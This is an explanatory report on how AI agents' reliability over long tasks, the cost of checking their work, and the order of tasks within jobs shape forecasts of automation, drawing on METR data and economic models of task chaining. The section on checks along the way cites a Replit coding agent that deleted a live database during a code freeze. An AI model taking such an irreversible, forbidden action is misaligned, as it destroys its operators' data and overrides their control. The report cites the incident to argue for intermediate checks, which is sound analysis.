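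Hamilton (2026) looked for this kind of departure in METR's data by fitting a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter to the half-life model. A shape of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means the rate falls as the task goes on. Every AI model had a shape below 1, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9, while people were at about 0.37. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes seldom fail later, whereas AI agents keep making random errors throughout. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate.

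The choice of curve matters most for work that needs high reliability. These are the 50% horizons at which the two four-hour tasks become worth handing over:

| Curve | Sales summary (needs 69%) | Supplier contract (needs 96%) | Gap at four months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 7 hours | 65 hours | 12 months |
| METR's logistic curve, slope 0.6 | 10 hours | 148 hours | 16 months |
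| Falling failure rate, Weibull shape 0.6 | 11 hours | 412 hours | 21 months |

The three curves give nearly the same result for the summary, but their results for the contract differ by a factor of six. The data don't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and METR's logistic curve for the other seven. Ord calculated that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's, and he calls horizons at that level deeply uncertain. Forecasts of when AI will take over work are therefore much less reliable where errors have serious consequences than where they do little harm.

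### Why the curve can't show recovery

A falling curve of this kind may not be evidence of recovery. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that averaging over tasks of different difficulty produces the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard half of its tasks and 16 hours on the easy half, with a constant failure rate within each task. Its average success rate is then 73% on one-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate that gave 73% at one hour would give 8% at eight. From the averages alone, the agent would appear to fail less often as it goes on. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

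Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations, because when tasks differ in difficulty, an agent tends to get the same result each time it attempts a given task. METR's agents do usually either pass a given task every time or fail it every time. After accounting for this, Zhao found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the data suggested that the rate rises.

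That result also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this assumption on two small open-weight models with chains of arithmetic. The model starts from a digit, multiplies it by the first number in one list, adds the first number in another, and repeats with the next pair. Each 24-step problem was also the first half of a 48-step problem. In the first experiment, one model attempted each of 100 problems eight times at both lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the 24-step problems and 573 of 800 attempts at the 48-step problems.

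Three more experiments on new problems found the same effect. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the problem had 96 steps. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although on the first model these added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words). These are small models doing arithmetic, and stronger agents working on software may behave differently. But the result shows that a model can fail at a step it is able to do, just because the step is part of a longer task. This could also happen when an employer gives an agent one long job instead of several short ones.

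### Errors that build up, and checks along the way

Zhao also tried giving the model the correct value after step 24 and having it do steps 25 to 48 as a new problem. Its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. This remedy requires a person or program to know the correct value at the halfway point.

The damage from an early mistake depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 attempts by a range of models at tasks of varying length. It reports that wherever a task was hard enough to cause errors, success fell steadily with length, by a roughly constant factor per step, as in Ord's model. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model. Success fell fastest on a cipher task, in which one wrong edit near the start ruins every later step however well the model reasons afterwards. The decline was moderate for most models on a ledger task, and for the strongest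 models it was gentlest on a third task, refchain.

Agents have become better at repairing their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of about 30 failed runs from each of two models, an early GPT-4 and a newer one. They found that the newer model adapted to mistakes much more, while GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had just failed. Time horizons already include the effect of these repairs, because METR scores only the final result, so the repairs are not a further reason to expect an agent to do better than its success rate.

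Agents correct errors less well when they have only their own judgement to rely on. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which early errors raised the error rate on later steps for models that answer without reasoning first, while the accuracy of the open model Qwen3, with its reasoning mode on, was fairly stable even at the hundredth turn. Other experiments in the review found that asking a model to reconsider can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A programming agent that runs its code and reads the error message has better information than an agent that rereads its own report.

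Li and colleagues also work out how far apart outside checks can be. If each step is right with probability at least s, given that the earlier ones were, a run of L steps is entirely right with probability at least s^L. If s = 0.95 and each stretch between checks must be error-free at least half the time, a stretch can be at most 13 steps long. A 100-step task then needs eight checks. If each check repairs a faulty stretch 99% of the time, the chance that any fault in the task goes unrepaired is at most 3.8%.

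A single check at the end, equally good at repairing faults, would do better on that count, with a chance of at most 1%. But 100 steps with a 95% success rate each have only a 0.6% chance of all being correct, so the final check would nearly always find an error and might require redoing all 100 steps. Checking every 13 steps limits the rework to one stretch at a time. It can also stop an agent before it does something irreversible. Li and colleagues cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database during a period when nobody was supposed to change the code.

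### Passing a test and getting accepted

The success rate in the delegation rule is how often the employer would accept the work. This can differ greatly from the success rate in a time horizon, which is usually how often the work passes an automatic test.

METR (2026) measured the gap on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code) and succeeds if the project's tests pass. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 patches from five AI models and 47 human patches that their projects had accepted years earlier, without being told who or what had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided all the maintainers' approval rates by 68%.

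Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem. METR also converted both sets of results into 50% horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. The exact ratio is uncertain because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers it a robust finding that horizons based on the tests are overstated.

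Under the rule, a test suite is a check that takes little effort to run and has a modest q. If 60 of 100 patches pass the tests and maintainers would accept 30 of those 60, the tests catch 40 of the 70 failures, so q is about 57%. The damage from the 30 failures they miss depends on what is wrong with the patches. Clumsy style does little harm until somebody has to change the code, while a patch that breaks another feature can do serious harm immediately.

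METR did not conclude that the agents were unable to write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review, and better instructions would probably fix many of the complaints. The models are also more than a year old. Tests can reject working code too, because developers often write them to confirm one particular change, according to OpenAI, which has reviewed coding benchmarks. In METR's sample, maintainers found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 problems.

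FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to measure directly whether maintainers would accept a change. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the first version's 150 tasks and listed the faults that would make them refuse a change (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and other solutions earn points for quality. In one task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines another way. The program's output was correct, but the solution failed because a later change to the function would have split the message in two.

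In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) set harder tasks than version 1.1, with model solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the earlier version. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in the company's comparison. The score measures quality, not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. Since an acceptable solution scores at most 100% and an unacceptable one scores zero, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's solutions must be acceptable. Cognition picked difficult tasks, so the share on ordinary changes is probably higher.

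### Who does the checking

As AI gets cheaper and better, checking makes up more of the total cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this point in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect the cost of automating work to keep falling as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time and experience. Human verification then becomes the scarce input that limits growth. They use this to explain why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds.

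The delegation rule can be used to calculate how much checking limits each person's output. Someone who spends a 40-hour week on four-hour tasks completes ten of them. If the AI never failed and the person only had to spend half an hour checking each result, the total would be 80. No improvement in the AI could raise it further unless checking also became quicker or employers stopped requiring it. This limit gives workers little protection, because if customers wanted no more of the work than before, one checker would do the work that took eight people before.

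Catalini and colleagues worry more about firms that stop checking. In their theory, AI can sometimes do work cheaply when checking it is too expensive, and a firm can still gain by using the output. Under the rule, if a missed failure does 400 hours' worth of damage but the firm bears only 40, with customers or the public bearing the rest, the firm will hand over the work once the AI succeeds 69% of the time. If the firm bore all the damage, it would wait until the AI succeeded 96% of the time. Catalini and colleagues also expect fewer people to be able to check work competently in future, because people learn to judge work by doing its routine parts, which AI takes over first.

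AI can also check work. FrontierCode already automates much of its checking. Programs run the tests and measure how much of the code an agent touched, and a language model judges style and readability against written criteria. But each task took a person more than 40 hours to create, much of it spent defining an acceptable answer and trying to fool the graders. Spread across a thousand similar pieces of work, 40 hours comes to less than two and a half minutes each, but for a single contract it is ten times as long as writing the contract. AI checking therefore suits refunds and routine code better than one-off projects, for which somebody would have to work out a new standard each time.

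Li and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that machines can do the routine checking once people have validated it, but people must set the standards. They also show that some errors can't be found just by reading the work. For example, a reference to an invented paper can look exactly like a real one, and only a search of the literature can tell them apart. A Deloitte report published by the Australian government contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, which came to light when a university researcher contacted the media. An AI checker could easily catch this kind of error, but only if it had access to court records.

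Catalini and colleagues object that AI checkers share blind spots with the AI that did the work. If a person catches 80% of failures and an AI checker independently catches 80% of the rest, only 4% of failures get through, and the success rate needed for the supplier contract falls from 96% to 82%. If the AI checker misses exactly the same failures as the person, the requirement stays at 96%. The real requirement must lie between these figures, and it will be higher when a model checks its own work. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts by one agent mostly succeed or fail together, which suggests that a second opinion from the same model will often repeat the first one's mistake.

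## Why the order and dependence of tasks matter

An exposure score adds up an occupation's tasks as though they were independent. The total is the same whether the exposed tasks follow one another or alternate with work only a person can do, and whether they are the hardest or easiest part of the job. Several economists have models in which these differences determine what happens to the worker.

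### One check for several steps

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes production as a sequence of steps, all of which must be finished. A firm can have a person do a step, or have AI do it and a person check the result. It can also have AI do several consecutive steps, called a task chain, and have a person check only the last output. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps and the data scientist checks only the draft, they have three pieces of work instead of five.

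In their model, the human time for each arrangement is:

by hand: T

AI with its own check: c ÷ p

task chain: c of the last step ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)

T, c and p mean the same as in the delegation rule, except that c here includes the time to write the prompt. The worker reruns the AI until it succeeds, so an AI that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average. With longer chains, the worker makes fewer checks, but each chain is more likely to fail.

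A simpler version, in which a person redoes failed work by hand, shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose a job has five steps that take 20 minutes each. Checking one step takes 5 minutes, checking the output of the whole chain takes 8, and the checks catch every failure. Then

separate checks = 5 × [5 + (1 − p) × 20]

task chain = 8 + (1 − p⁵) × 100

| Success rate per step | Chance that all five steps succeed | Separate checks | Task chain |
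|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35 min | 49 min |
| 95% | 77% | 30 min | 31 min |
| 98% | 90% | 27 min | 18 min |

Doing everything by hand takes 100 minutes, so AI saves more than half the time in every row, and a rater would mark all five steps as exposed in each one. But once the AI's success rate rises above about 95%, the best arrangement changes from checking every step to checking the job once at the end, and the worker spends about half as much time on it as with the 90% AI.

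The crossover depends on what happens after a failure. If the worker has the AI rerun a failed chain instead of redoing the work by hand, as Demirer and colleagues assume, the chain is already better at any success rate above about 75%. That assumption is generous, given Nguyen and Fithian's finding that repeated attempts mostly succeed or fail together. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps may also overstate how often a chain works if agents make more mistakes on the same steps when they are part of a longer task, as Zhao's models did.

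### Steps that go to AI although people do them better

Chains can also include work that a person does better. Demirer and colleagues give an example of three consecutive steps, whose times can be read as minutes.

| Step | By hand | Check | AI success rate | AI with its own check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

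If each step is assigned separately, the first two should go to the person and the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Having AI do all three in a chain takes 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes, even though AI gets the second step wrong 70% of the time. The chain is faster because nobody has to spend 25 minutes doing or checking the first step, and giving the second step to a person would break the chain.

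This result depends on retries taking little of a person's time, since the chain takes almost four attempts on average. If a person redid a failed chain by hand, the chained arrangement would take 33 minutes, against about 36 for the step-by-step one, and most of its advantage would disappear. The example also assumes that a four-minute check at the end will reveal a mistake in a step that takes 25 minutes to check directly. This is plausible for software, where a crash shows that something went wrong earlier, but much less so for a legal opinion, because a lawyer who reads a well-argued conclusion may have no sign that the AI misread a statute at the start.

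The order of the steps can matter as much as their number. In another of the paper's examples, a job has two steps that suit AI (8 minutes by hand, 6 to check, 70% success) and two that don't (6 by hand, 3.5 to check, 30% success). A suitable step done alone takes 8.6 minutes with AI, slightly more than by hand. If the two kinds of step alternate, people do all four and the job takes 28 minutes. If the suitable steps are adjacent, AI does them as a chain in 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the job takes 24.2. The exposure score is the same in both cases because half the steps suit AI, but AI does those steps only when they are adjacent.

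Peyman Shahidi, who co-wrote the paper, compares lecturing with tutoring in Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, an article from MIT's business school. The two jobs involve similar tasks, but a lecturer prepares material in advance, in a long stretch that AI could take over, while a tutor has to respond to each of a student's answers.

Chains become worthwhile at particular levels of reliability, so gains from better AI can arrive in jumps. Demirer and colleagues model a job with one easy and one hard step, with AI quality ranging from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI. From there to about 0.92, it uses AI only for the easy step, and each improvement saves less time than the last. Above 0.92, it chains both steps, and the time savings grow faster again. Extrapolating from the middle range would therefore greatly underestimate the change.

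### Evidence that AI work comes in runs

To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues used the human exposure ratings of Eloundou and colleagues to identify which steps AI could do, and Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to identify which steps it was doing. O*NET does not include the order of tasks, so they had a GPT model arrange each occupation's tasks into a workflow. They also took the order of steps from business processes documented by the American Productivity & Quality Center, whose members list activities in the order they perform them.

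In the O*NET data, tasks done with AI formed runs of 1.45 tasks on average, longer than was typical across 1,000 random shuffles of the tasks. In the documented processes the average was 1.16, also longer than expected by chance. The runs are still short, since an average of 1.45 means that more than half of them consist of a single task.

The researchers then compared similar tasks in different occupations, using 10,708 tasks that O*NET groups under shared work activities. A task was 11 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if the task just before it was, and the same was true of the task just after it. By comparison, people did about 13% of all the O*NET tasks in the study with AI. Controlling for the occupational group or the type of activity reduced each effect to between 4 and 6 points. With these controls, whether people used AI for tasks two places away made almost no difference.

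That last result helps to rule out the explanation that people in some occupations are simply keener on AI, because AI use on one task should then go with use on all the others, including those two places away. But neighbouring tasks also tend to be similar, and a person who has Claude summarise some findings may well have it draft the report too, while reading both outputs carefully. The data cover AI use on adjacent tasks but can't show whether anyone skipped a check in between. Demirer and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

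The evidence that scattered steps hold back AI use is more mixed. Among 525 documented processes, those whose exposed steps were more scattered used AI for fewer of their steps than processes with similar shares of exposed steps. One standard deviation more scatter went with 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations less AI use. Among 872 O*NET occupations, the effect was close to zero and could have been chance. The researchers think the effect shows up only where people recorded the real order of the work. That may be right, but the data on documented processes also have a weakness, because each step was given the exposure rating and AI use of the most similar O*NET task. The share of exposed steps predicted AI use in both datasets, so order seems to add to the exposure score rather than replace it.

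### When task qualities multiply

Dependence between tasks can also raise the value of the person who remains. The idea goes back to 1993, when Kremer, in *The O-Ring Theory*, described production in which every task has to go well for the product to be worth much. The name refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply it to jobs that AI partly automates. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains their model, in which a job's output is the product of the quality of its n tasks:

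output = quality₁ × quality₂ × … × qualityₙ

A worker has h hours and splits them evenly, so each task gets h/n hours and its quality is a × h/n, where a is the worker's ability. If machines take over k tasks and do them at quality θ, the worker spreads the same h hours over the rest:

output before = (a × h/n)ⁿ

output after = θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker divides ten hours equally among five tasks, and two hours on a task gives it a quality of 1. Output is the product of the five qualities, so it is also 1. If a machine takes over two tasks at the same quality, the worker has three hours and twenty minutes for each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.67, and output rises to 1.67³, or about 4.6. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Output still roughly triples if the machine's quality is only 0.8, and it falls below its original level only if the machine's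 quality is under about 0.46. The job's exposure score would be 40%, which many people would read as 40% of the work gone.

The size of the gain depends on the assumption that quality grows in proportion to time. If quality grew with the square root of time, the same change would raise output by a factor of 2.2, and if extra hours did nothing for quality, there would be no gain. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, gives cases where extra time plausibly helps, such as a manager who spends less time scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation. But call centre customers may gain little when a representative spends twice as long on a password reset.

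Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores that add up tasks will overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another in this way. Their conclusion holds for the value of each worker, but not necessarily for the number of workers. If each worker produces 4.6 times as much and customers want no more than before, a firm needs fewer than a quarter as many workers.

The gain also lasts only while some task is left for the worker. Imas considers a firm deciding whether to spend $10 million to automate one more task. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm saves some time but keeps the worker, whereas automating the last task saves the entire wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, whose exposure scores are much higher. The same reasoning implies that a worker's position could improve with each task that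 AI takes over, until it takes over the last one. Gans adds that the effect on pay becomes hard to predict once full automation is a credible threat, because the employer then has an alternative to the worker.

Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model and the chain model of Demirer and colleagues can give opposite forecasts for a step that AI does badly. In the O-ring model, that step is what makes the person valuable, while in the chain model the firm may still include it in a chain of AI steps. The forecasts differ because the chain model assumes that a step either succeeds or fails, and that a final check finds any failure so AI can try again. In the O-ring model, quality is a matter of degree, and weak work lowers the value of everything around it. Code that must pass a set of tests is closer to the chain model, and a negotiation, which nobody can rerun, is closer to the O-ring model.

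### Expert tasks and simple ones

Automation's effect on pay and employment may depend on which tasks remain in a job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) start from the fact that employers hire people for whole jobs, so everyone in an occupation must be able to do all of its remaining tasks. A person can do only tasks up to their level of expertise. If machines take the simple tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify, pay rises, and employment falls. If machines take the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

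Their main example compares accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost their more demanding tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
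|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay is adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They rated a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a particular field. This measure is indirect, but it predicts which occupations pay more.

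The study also gives some support to counting tasks. Occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink and those that gained tasks tended to grow, separately from any change in expertise. So a count of tasks may help predict employment even when it can't predict pay. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for what happened to accounting clerks, which is that each clerk became so productive that employers had all the bookkeeping they wanted.

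A call centre could see either outcome at the same exposure score. If AI takes the routine inquiries and leaves the complicated complaints to people, the theory predicts fewer and better-paid representatives. If AI supplies the product knowledge and leaves people to greet and reassure customers, the theory predicts more representatives on lower pay. The raters who produce exposure scores don't record whether an exposed task is one of the harder or easier parts of the job.

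Workers in the same occupation can also fare differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and estimated how much time workers in each occupation spend on each category. Workers spend more than half their time on one category in only 2% of occupations. Freund and Mann then used wage histories to estimate how good people are at different kinds of work, and simulated what happens when language models take over information processing. In the simulation, office workers who had specialised in information processing left their jobs and lost pay. Colleagues who were better with customers or at coordination stayed and earned more. People who moved into these jobs once the jobs no longer required the automated skill gained the most. The model holds the price of each occupation's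 output fixed, so these projections leave out the effects of cheaper services on demand.

### What a time horizon picks up

Unlike an exposure score, a time horizon captures the change in reliability. In the example with five 20-minute steps, if the agent fails at a constant rate, as in Ord's half-life rule, a 90% success rate per step corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, and 98% to about 11.4 hours. Chaining the steps becomes better than checking each one separately when the agent completes the whole 100-minute job about 78% of the time, which is close to an 80% horizon of 100 minutes. So for a job like this one, a horizon could help predict when a firm will stop checking the intermediate steps.

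A time horizon can capture the dependence between tasks because a long task is a chain of dependent steps. An agent that completes an eight-hour software task has done many such steps without human help. But METR's researchers chose where each chain starts and stops. They supply the instructions and files, leave out steps that belong to somebody else, and make sure that a program can check from the final output whether the work succeeded. In an ordinary job, the agent's chain stops wherever the next step needs a signature, a phone call or physical work.

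Suppose two occupations each have four hours a day of work that AI can do. In one, the work is a single stretch. In the other, it is twelve stretches of 20 minutes, each followed by a client meeting or a physical task. When the best agents' horizon grows from one hour to eight, workers in the first occupation can delegate their stretch in longer pieces. Workers in the second gain only from fewer mistakes on work that was already well within the agents' horizon. Using horizons to forecast automation would therefore require knowing how long the unbroken stretches are in each occupation. Researchers have used language models to estimate the order of O*NET tasks and, separately, their duration, and combining the two would give at least a rough answer.

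### When firms redesign the work

The current order of work was designed for people, and firms can change it. They can group the steps that suit AI, require one approval at the end instead of four along the way, or give steps that don't suit AI to a specialist. If firms could rearrange work freely, it would no longer matter how exposed steps are scattered through a job, and an exposure score that only counts those steps would predict automation better in the long run than over the next year or two.

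Demirer and colleagues allow for redesign in the second half of their model. A firm pays a worker for all the skills a job needs, for every hour worked. A professor who wipes the board does so at a professor's wage. Splitting the job saves on pay but costs time, because one worker has to hand over to another:

cost of a job = total skill required × (working time + hand-off time)

In one of their examples, a step needs skill 2 for four hours and the next needs skill 4 for two hours, with a five-hour hand-off between them. One worker doing both costs 6 × 6 = 36. Two workers cost 2 × (4 + 5) + 4 × 2 = 26, so the firm splits the work. If AI brings both steps down to skill 2 and two hours, one worker costs 16 and two cost 18, so the firm merges the jobs. With other numbers, AI could make splitting cheaper, so the model gives no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower.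 *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that AI could also change jobs without automating anything, just by reducing how much context people lose when work changes hands.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports some signs that tasks are being regrouped. Job postings that involve AI ask for slightly more tasks than others, 3.35 against 3.19. They also combine tasks in less familiar ways. On average, 8.4% of the task pairs in these postings had appeared in fewer than 200 postings before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other postings. Nearly all of these uncommon pairs join two tasks that were each already common.

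Part of this difference comes from how the researchers sorted the postings, since a job that asks for AI skills will include AI tasks, which clients rarely combined with anything a few years ago. The most common kind of new pair combines an AI task with a traditional one. Chin and colleagues caution against concluding that AI has caused traditional tasks to be recombined with one another. Freelance clients can also change what they ask for with each posting, while an employer with permanent staff must consider contracts, managers and customers.

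How far a job can be redesigned depends on why its tasks are grouped together. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu argue that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks", and that AI's effect depends on how costly it is to take a task out of the job. Princeton's notes on a talk about this work list three reasons why tasks stay in one job: people need to synchronise their actions, doing one task teaches them something they need for another, or the employer can measure only the joint result. The example is radiologists, who read scans but also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them, but the specialty is now among the best paid and is hiring at record levels.

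Redesign can take a long time even where it is possible. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines how AT&T replaced telephone operators with automatic switching in the twentieth century. Connecting calls affected so many other parts of the business that the company had to adapt those parts along with the machines. Even then, automatic switching paid off only in larger markets, and spread as the technology improved or the areas it served grew.

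## Judgement and coordination in whole projects

To redesign a job, as AT&T did when it replaced its operators, people have to decide what to change, wait to learn whether they chose well, and coordinate with other departments. Task lists describe this work vaguely or omit it. METR's original tasks also omit it, because a researcher writes the instructions and a program scores the result. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tried to measure parts of this work directly.

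### Deciding what is worth doing

AI companies have improved their models' coding and maths partly through reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score each attempt. According to Newsroom America's account of MIT Technology Review's reporting, companies find the method harder to use when nobody can define success precisely or check it quickly, as when a researcher chooses a new topic. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes two kinds of work that depend on such judgement.

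In the first, AI models design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rate the designs. A good evaluation has to test something the researchers don't already know, be hard to cheat on and be practical to run. No program can check whether an idea meets those conditions. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. METR's own wording is milder, placing newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, so that a design can be good enough to discuss but not to run. Only METR's wording shows that the designs improved, but it isn't precise enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

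A stronger model showed a similar weakness in an earlier test. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed. On a separate, open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. This evidence is one task and an overall impression, without a score, but like the evaluation-design result, it suggests that models are better at meeting a standard than at choosing one.

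The second kind of judgement in the November update is scoring philosophical arguments, which models did worse than people. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a test that METR (2026) also gave to Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) explains the approach. Nobody can look up whether a moral theory is true, but people can often agree on whether a particular objection to it is good. So a model reads a position and a critique of it, then rates the critique from 0 to 1 on seven points, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target and how good it is overall. The researchers compare these ratings with those of human experts.

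One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters rated its strength near zero, because a statement about what somebody believes is an ordinary fact, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. The good objection is that the second premise is implicitly a moral claim, since some of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are moral ones.

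*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula that turns such differences into a score:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference between the model's rating and the reference rater's, so 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is the worst possible. "Dead weight" is text unrelated to the criticism, and "single issue" is whether the critique sticks to one point. A different rule applies to critiques the human finds unclear. On the bad critique, Opus 4's errors on strength and correctness add 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.28 to its loss before its overall rating is counted. The human rater furthest from the reference on strength has a total loss of 0.045.

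"Short of people" therefore means that models agree with the reference rater less than other people do. Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in Cooper and colleagues' dataset. The other raters are colleagues who discuss their larger disagreements, though the dataset keeps their original ratings. A model with a sound but different view of philosophy would lose points. However, the Aunt Dahlia case, which the researchers call fairly typical, is a plain mistake. The model reached a wrong conclusion without thinking much. More capable models did better on the dataset, but letting a model reason at length before answering usually didn't help.

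### Whole deliverables

A client who hires a freelancer has already decided what to buy. Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether AI can produce that work to a professional standard, and their results differ widely.

GDPval is OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compare the AI's output with a human expert's without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's first results, the best model matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses complete freelance projects, and human judges compare each AI result with the one a paid professional delivered. When the index came out in October 2025, the highest score was 2.5%, or six projects out of 240, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index*.

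The gap is just as wide for a single model. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71% of GDPval comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 scored 2.5%.

Most of the difference probably comes from what the AI has to make. GDPval tasks mainly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a language model can write as text or generate with code. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, game development and video animation (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wants a minute of animated advertising for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice. An agent doing this work needs to operate professional graphics software and judge how the result looks, as a designer would. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase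 in Digital Labor Automation* lists using such software among current agents' weakest skills.

The projects are also bigger. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on the 240 projects, an average of at least 25 hours each, compared with about seven for a GDPval task. But size doesn't explain the low scores, because success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and for the three newest models it is flat or rises slightly. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that takes a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore declines to calculate a time horizon. The MIT survey of O*NET tasks also found a flat curve, but its 700-word limit on answers may have made long tasks too easy. The Remote Labor Index has no such limit and its curve is also flat, so the limit may not explain the MIT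 result, although even the best model's curve on the index is based on fewer than 40 successes.

Neither benchmark requires the AI to work out what the client should want. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness, but note that high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A low score, such as 2.5%, can show that an agent fails at making things, such as a model of a ring, but it is not evidence about the agent's judgement or its ability to work with others.

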